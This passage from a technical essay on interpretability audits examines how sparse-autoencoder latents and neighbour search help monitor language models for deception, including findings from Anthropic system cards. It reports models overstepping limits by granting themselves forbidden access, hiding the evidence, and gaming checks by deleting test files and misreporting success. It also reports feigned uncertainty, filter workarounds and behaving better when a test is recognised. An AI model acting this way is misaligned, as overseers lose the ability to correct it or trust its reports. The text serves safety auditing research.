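The comparisons so far have been between latents in the same layer. Researchers also use decoder cosine to link latents in successive layers, for example to look for earlier latents that activate a deception latent. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many of these links decoder cosine finds.

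Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which reads the current activation and adds an update to it. The researchers worked with three dictionaries for Pythia-160M: one for the activations after layer 7, one for the MLP's update in layer 8, and one for the activations after layer 8. They looked for sets of three latents, one from each dictionary, in which the first two together seemed to predict the third. To test a set, they removed the update latent's contribution wherever the first two were active and measured how much the third latent's activation changed. They counted a change of at least two standard deviations as a strong effect.

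Of the 262,735 sets that passed the filters, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. Decoder cosine predicted strong effects well. They occurred in 70.2% of sets where the update latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, nearly five times the overall rate. Part of this increase is inevitable, because removing a vector that points in almost the same direction as the target's will usually reduce the target's activation.

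But a search by cosine would have missed most of the sets with a strong effect. In 88.0% of them, the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the other latents. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. A search that kept only update latents above 0.7 would have had a precision of 70% and found 2,254 of the 38,125 sets, or about 6%.

The gap was smaller in Gemma 3 4B, a newer and larger model. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 sets that their method ranked highest, and 12,139 had a strong effect. In 53.6% of these 12,139 sets, both cosines were below 0.7. The 30,000 sets with the highest cosines between update latent and target included 68.2% of the strong effects. Because the testing was partial, the figures for the two models aren't directly comparable.

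These results are about which latents influence each other, and two latents can be related in meaning without either influencing the other. An auditor who has found a secrecy latent in one layer and wants to know what activates it shouldn't rely on cosine similarity alone. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether that latent's neighbours in its own layer are also about secrecy.

### Why these figures don't give a unique yield

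Lin and colleagues list the results of a neighbour search and a label search side by side, so their lists, taken at face value, come closest to giving a unique yield. For the Robert seed, the only relevant decoder neighbour is also on the label list, so the unique yield is 0 out of 3. For the quality seed, all three decoder neighbours are relevant on the loosest reading of the topic, and none is among the first three on the label list, so the unique yield is 3 out of 3.

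The second figure is an example of how easily the score inflates. As with the Llama latents about threats to humanity, the only evidence that the neighbours are relevant is their labels, so searching the labels for "approval", "improvement" and "best" would have found all three.

To get around this, researchers have to judge relevance by something other than labels. Both EleutherAI and Zhang and Wang partly do so, since their judges read the text that activates each latent, and Droste and colleagues measure effects directly. But none of them ran the other searches with the same effort and then removed the latents those searches found. Their figures can show whether neighbours are related, or how many related latents cosine similarity misses, but not how many of the neighbours the other searches would have missed.

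The other obstacle is that none of the measurements starts from a set of safety latents, and results for ordinary latents may not carry over. Safety latents may be rarer than average, which would mean fewer close neighbours. They may also depend on more context, while the clearest successes above involve single words. And an auditor often needs more than a latent on a related topic. No published study seems to have measured unique yield for safety latents.

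## How latents were chosen in Anthropic's audits of its own models

Anthropic uses safety latents to audit its models before release and describes some of this work in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a model that it gave only to selected partners in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity. The researchers found latents by contrasting texts, reading which latents were active, and judging from their meanings which might matter. They report no neighbour search in any of these analyses, although they may have run one without reporting it.

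### An alarm on training transcripts

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, which the researchers used to identify matching latents. They added notable latents they had found while studying individual transcripts.

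During post-training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. The pipeline flagged a transcript if that activation would rank in the top 1% on a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. The researchers filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst groups themselves.

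Taking the maximum catches latents that are strongly active on only one token, but it also makes long transcripts more likely to raise an alarm. If a latent exceeds its threshold at random on one token in a million, a 10,000-token transcript has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and a 50,000-token one has nearly a 5% chance. The calibration transcripts therefore need to be about as long as the ones under review.

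Some of the published examples look worse than others. A latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. Latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while the model got around a limit on its tools. A latent for guilt and shame was active while it planned to empty files it couldn't delete.

In the last case, a bug had removed the deletion tool and emptying the files was a valid solution, so many reviewers would call this a false alarm. Anthropic still thought it worth attention, because rewarding the model for doing something it represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

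These few examples out of many show that the method can find real problems. They don't show how often it does, which can't be judged without knowing how many transcripts were flagged, what share of those deserved a human reader, and how many bad transcripts were not flagged.

### Latents that were active during a cover-up

In rare cases, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. Anthropic examined transcripts of two such cases from its staff's coding sessions. In one, the model gave itself access it wasn't permitted to use and arranged for the evidence to disappear. Latents for backdoors and malware were active while it planned this, and latents for strategic manipulation were active while it cleaned up.

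In the other session, the model accidentally found an answer that its instructions had put off limits. It submitted the answer anyway and overstated its uncertainty to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying latent was active during the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation followed while the model disguised what it knew.

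This is better evidence than the secrecy latent's activity in the Secret Agenda game, where the latent might have been active just because the prompt was full of secrets. Here the latents became active partway through a transcript, when the behaviour changed. But the model was also writing out its reasoning about how plausible its answer would look, and a latent for avoiding suspicion might respond to that text even if someone else had written it.

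A less serious case avoids this problem. After a safety filter blocked it, the model wrote a workaround, and several secrecy latents were active even though the text didn't mention concealment. Other evidence suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, so Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

The researchers call these latents a "cluster" but do not specify whether the latents have similar decoder vectors, have similar meanings or are only active together. If their decoder vectors are similar, an auditor who had found one latent could have found the others by searching its neighbours.

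### How each analysis selected its latents

| Analysis | How the researchers selected latents or other vectors |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of training transcripts | Activity on contrasting texts, plus latents noticed in earlier transcripts |
| Individual cases of rule-breaking | Activity during the episode; in some analyses, attribution |
| Causes of destructive actions | Latents whose meaning seemed relevant, tested by steering, alongside emotion and persona vectors |
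| Changes over post-training | Activity in different versions of the model, compared with steering effects |
| Effects of evaluation awareness | No latents; vectors from contrasting prompts |

The researchers don't explain how they chose which active latents to show in the individual cases. Hundreds of latents may be active on a token, and a reader who sees only the ones for manipulation and malware can't tell how many harmless ones were equally active.

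Anthropic studied destructive actions by cutting off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive without permission, then having the model continue from there many times. Steering with vectors for calm emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and careful personalities had the opposite effect. The three groups of vectors with reliable effects all represent emotions or personas, so choosing latents by their meaning doesn't seem to have produced a group with similarly reliable effects.

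The researchers found no clear correlation between how a latent's activation changed over post-training and its effect in steering, and that effect often changed during training. Vetter and colleagues had similarly found in much smaller models that a latent's rank by activation change didn't predict its steering effect.

### One comparison by cosine

Anthropic steered with a latent for unsafe and risky code in a session where the model searched for login credentials it lacked. Turning the latent down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model then refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

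The researchers' explanation is that the latent represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. To support this, they compared the latent with their emotion vectors, and the ten closest were all for negative, agitated emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

This resembles a neighbour search, but it ranks emotion vectors instead of latents. If there were 171 of them, as in Anthropic's earlier work on emotions, and the model has at least 4,096 dimensions, the best match among as many random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.05 or less. The similarity is therefore probably real, but it is small, since a cosine of 0.13 means the emotion direction accounts for under 2% of the latent's squared length. The ten matches also aren't independent confirmations, because the vectors for hatred, disgust and rage are presumably similar.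 The refusals are better evidence for the explanation than the cosines.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) points to a tension between this work and another part of the same system card. In the destructive sessions, negative emotions restrained the model. But when the model was failing at a task, the activation of a desperation vector rose before the model took a dishonest shortcut and fell once it had found one, which suggests that a negative emotion might drive bad behaviour.

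One explanation is that the model has something that functions like emotions, and different emotions lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Peiris prefers the explanation that the model represents situations, such as running out of options or having a clear path to a goal. The emotion vectors would then pick up only the part of each situation that people describe in emotional language. The difference matters for monitoring, because a model that calmly conceals something might not activate any emotion vector.

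The cover-ups would be a good test, but the researchers report only latents and written descriptions of activations for them, not emotion vectors. Peiris suggests running the emotion vectors on these episodes, and also computing the cosines between the concealment latents and the emotion vectors, as the researchers did for risky code. The cosines would be quick to compute but less conclusive than the activations. A concealment latent could be perpendicular to every emotion vector while other latents, active at the same moment, carried the emotion, and only the activations can show whether that happened.

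### Earlier and later audits

In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers relied more on comparing versions of the model. They looked for latents whose activity on texts from alignment tests increased over post-training, and found some that represented fake or suspicious content. Suppressing the representations of suspicious content made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more, which suggested that part of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them as tests. OpenAI ranked latents by a similar comparison to find its misaligned-persona latents.

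In February 2026, Anthropic also suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and it used the same general method on Mythos Preview. It built the Mythos Preview vectors by contrasting prompts, for example ones in which an agent recognises a test and ones in which it doesn't. Suppressing these vectors modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. This approach doesn't use the dictionary, since the researchers build the direction they want instead of searching for a matching latent.

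In the later card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic again monitors training transcripts with latents from contrasting pairs. The role of latents in the newest audits is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes how the company scored Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of a test, to something the model chose to do.

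In the audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The scoring rule that cheema quotes refers only to "readouts", which could mean latents, written descriptions of activations, or both.

### Reading an activation as text

Those written descriptions come from a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The English description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of active latents, which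 makes part of the search unnecessary.

With this method, an auditor doesn't need to pick a seed, trust a latent's label or rely on the dictionary having a latent for the right concept. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, although its instructions forbade modifying test files, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions referred to a grader who might check the work. Anthropic found no latent for awareness of a grader, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have one. If so, no search of the dictionary could have found one, whichever latent it started from. The researchers didn't test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

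Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the method, also reports an auditing game. The company had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without the training data used to implant the motive, an auditor with the descriptions identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools but no descriptions.

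The method's descriptions can include invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that didn't appear in the text. An auditor can catch this kind of error by rereading the text, but claims about the model's private reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, only for leading to a good reconstruction. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model, so it may fill gaps with text that such a model would be likely to produce. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

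For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a vector for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts and found that it correlated only weakly with judgements based on the descriptions. The researchers considered the vector somewhat noisy, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the descriptions were wrong.

The verbaliser also needs a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens of output, whereas checking whether a latent is active takes one dot product per token. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so for now auditors have to use latents or other detectors that need little compute to choose which activations to describe.

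### Widening the list after a real case

Neighbour search could be useful when adding latents noticed in individual transcripts, as Anthropic's researchers did. Suppose an auditor has linked a latent for strategic manipulation to cover-ups in coding sessions. The auditor can find other relevant latents in those sessions by reading which ones are active, so the neighbours worth adding are for situations the auditor hasn't seen yet, such as manipulation in a negotiation or in a report to a manager. If the dictionary has separate latents for manipulation in different contexts, as Zhang and Wang found for pronouns, these latents could point in nearly the same direction as the known latent and still be inactive in every case the auditor has seen.

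That also makes them hard to test, because the known cases won't activate them. The auditor has to get transcripts from the new situations, including bad ones, before deciding whether a neighbour belongs on the list.

The best comparison is between good and bad transcripts that begin the same way. The auditor can cut a transcript off before the decisive moment, let the model continue it many times, and sort the continuations by what the model did. For its emotion vectors, Anthropic similarly compared turns before a destructive action with turns before the model stopped to think. The good and bad transcripts should also match in length and in where the relevant tokens appear. Otherwise a latent can be selected for an irrelevant reason, like the supposed jailbreak latents that only marked the start of a text.

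Testing 20 neighbours also calls for the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold for each neighbour from 5% to 0.25%. If a neighbour is no more likely to be active on the bad side of a pair than on the good side, the chance that the bad side wins in all nine of nine pairs is 1 in 512, or 0.2%, which is just below the threshold. With 30 pairs, the bad side would have to win at least 24.

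The neighbour should also rarely activate strongly on harmless text about the same subject, such as a lesson on computer security, a detective story or an honest report about fraud. The auditor can measure how often the latent exceeds the alarm threshold on such text. If it does so on 30% of these texts, compared with 1% of ordinary transcripts, it mostly detects the topic. The "deception" latent that was more active for crewmates than for impostors in *Among Us* would probably fail this test. Anthropic's pipeline removes such cases after they have raised an alarm, but leaving the latent off the list takes less work.

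Steering can then show whether the neighbour affects the behaviour. The auditor should first remove the component that the neighbour shares with the seed, and compare the result with random directions. The risky-code latent is a reason to try both directions and several strengths, and to count refusals separately. In that session, an auditor who only turned the latent up could have concluded that it protects against bad behaviour, and one who only turned it down could have concluded that it causes bad behaviour.

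A steering effect should count for less than the other two checks. A neighbour that distinguishes bad transcripts from good ones and stays inactive on harmless text can join the monitoring list even if steering with it does nothing, but a steering effect alone isn't enough. The checks also need repeating on later versions of the model, because Anthropic saw latents' effects change during training.

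### What a longer list costs

At the threshold Anthropic used, one latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If n latents flag transcripts independently, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless transcript is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Latents on the list | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Close neighbours will often raise alarms on the same transcripts, so the real figures would be lower. But neighbours that are active only when the seed is active add nothing to the search, and those that could find new cases also add the most false alarms.

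Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain the bad behaviour, and the seed latent flags 60 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get 1,059 transcripts, of which about one in 18 is bad. Now suppose the auditor adds 20 neighbours, each of which independently flags 1% of the harmless transcripts, and the seed and neighbours together catch 80 of the 100 bad ones. They also flag about 19,000 harmless transcripts, so only about one in 239 flagged transcripts is bad. The neighbours therefore add about 900 false alarms for each additional bad transcript they catch.

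Raising the thresholds would reduce this. To keep the combined false alarm rate for all 21 latents at 1%, each latent could flag only about 0.05% of harmless transcripts. Even in a calibration set of 10,000 harmless transcripts, only about five would score above each latent's threshold, which makes the threshold hard to set accurately. Higher thresholds would also miss some bad transcripts, possibly including ones that the seed caught on its own before its threshold was raised.

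It would be better to add neighbours one at a time, on transcripts whose content the auditor already knows, and keep each one only if the extra cases it catches justify the extra alarms. The auditor can also use the method that needs less compute to flag transcripts, then use the other to describe activations from those transcripts. In the example, describing one activation from each flagged transcript, at 300 tokens per description, would take about 5.7 million tokens. If transcripts average 10,000 tokens, describing every activation in all the transcripts, flagged or not, would take 300 billion.
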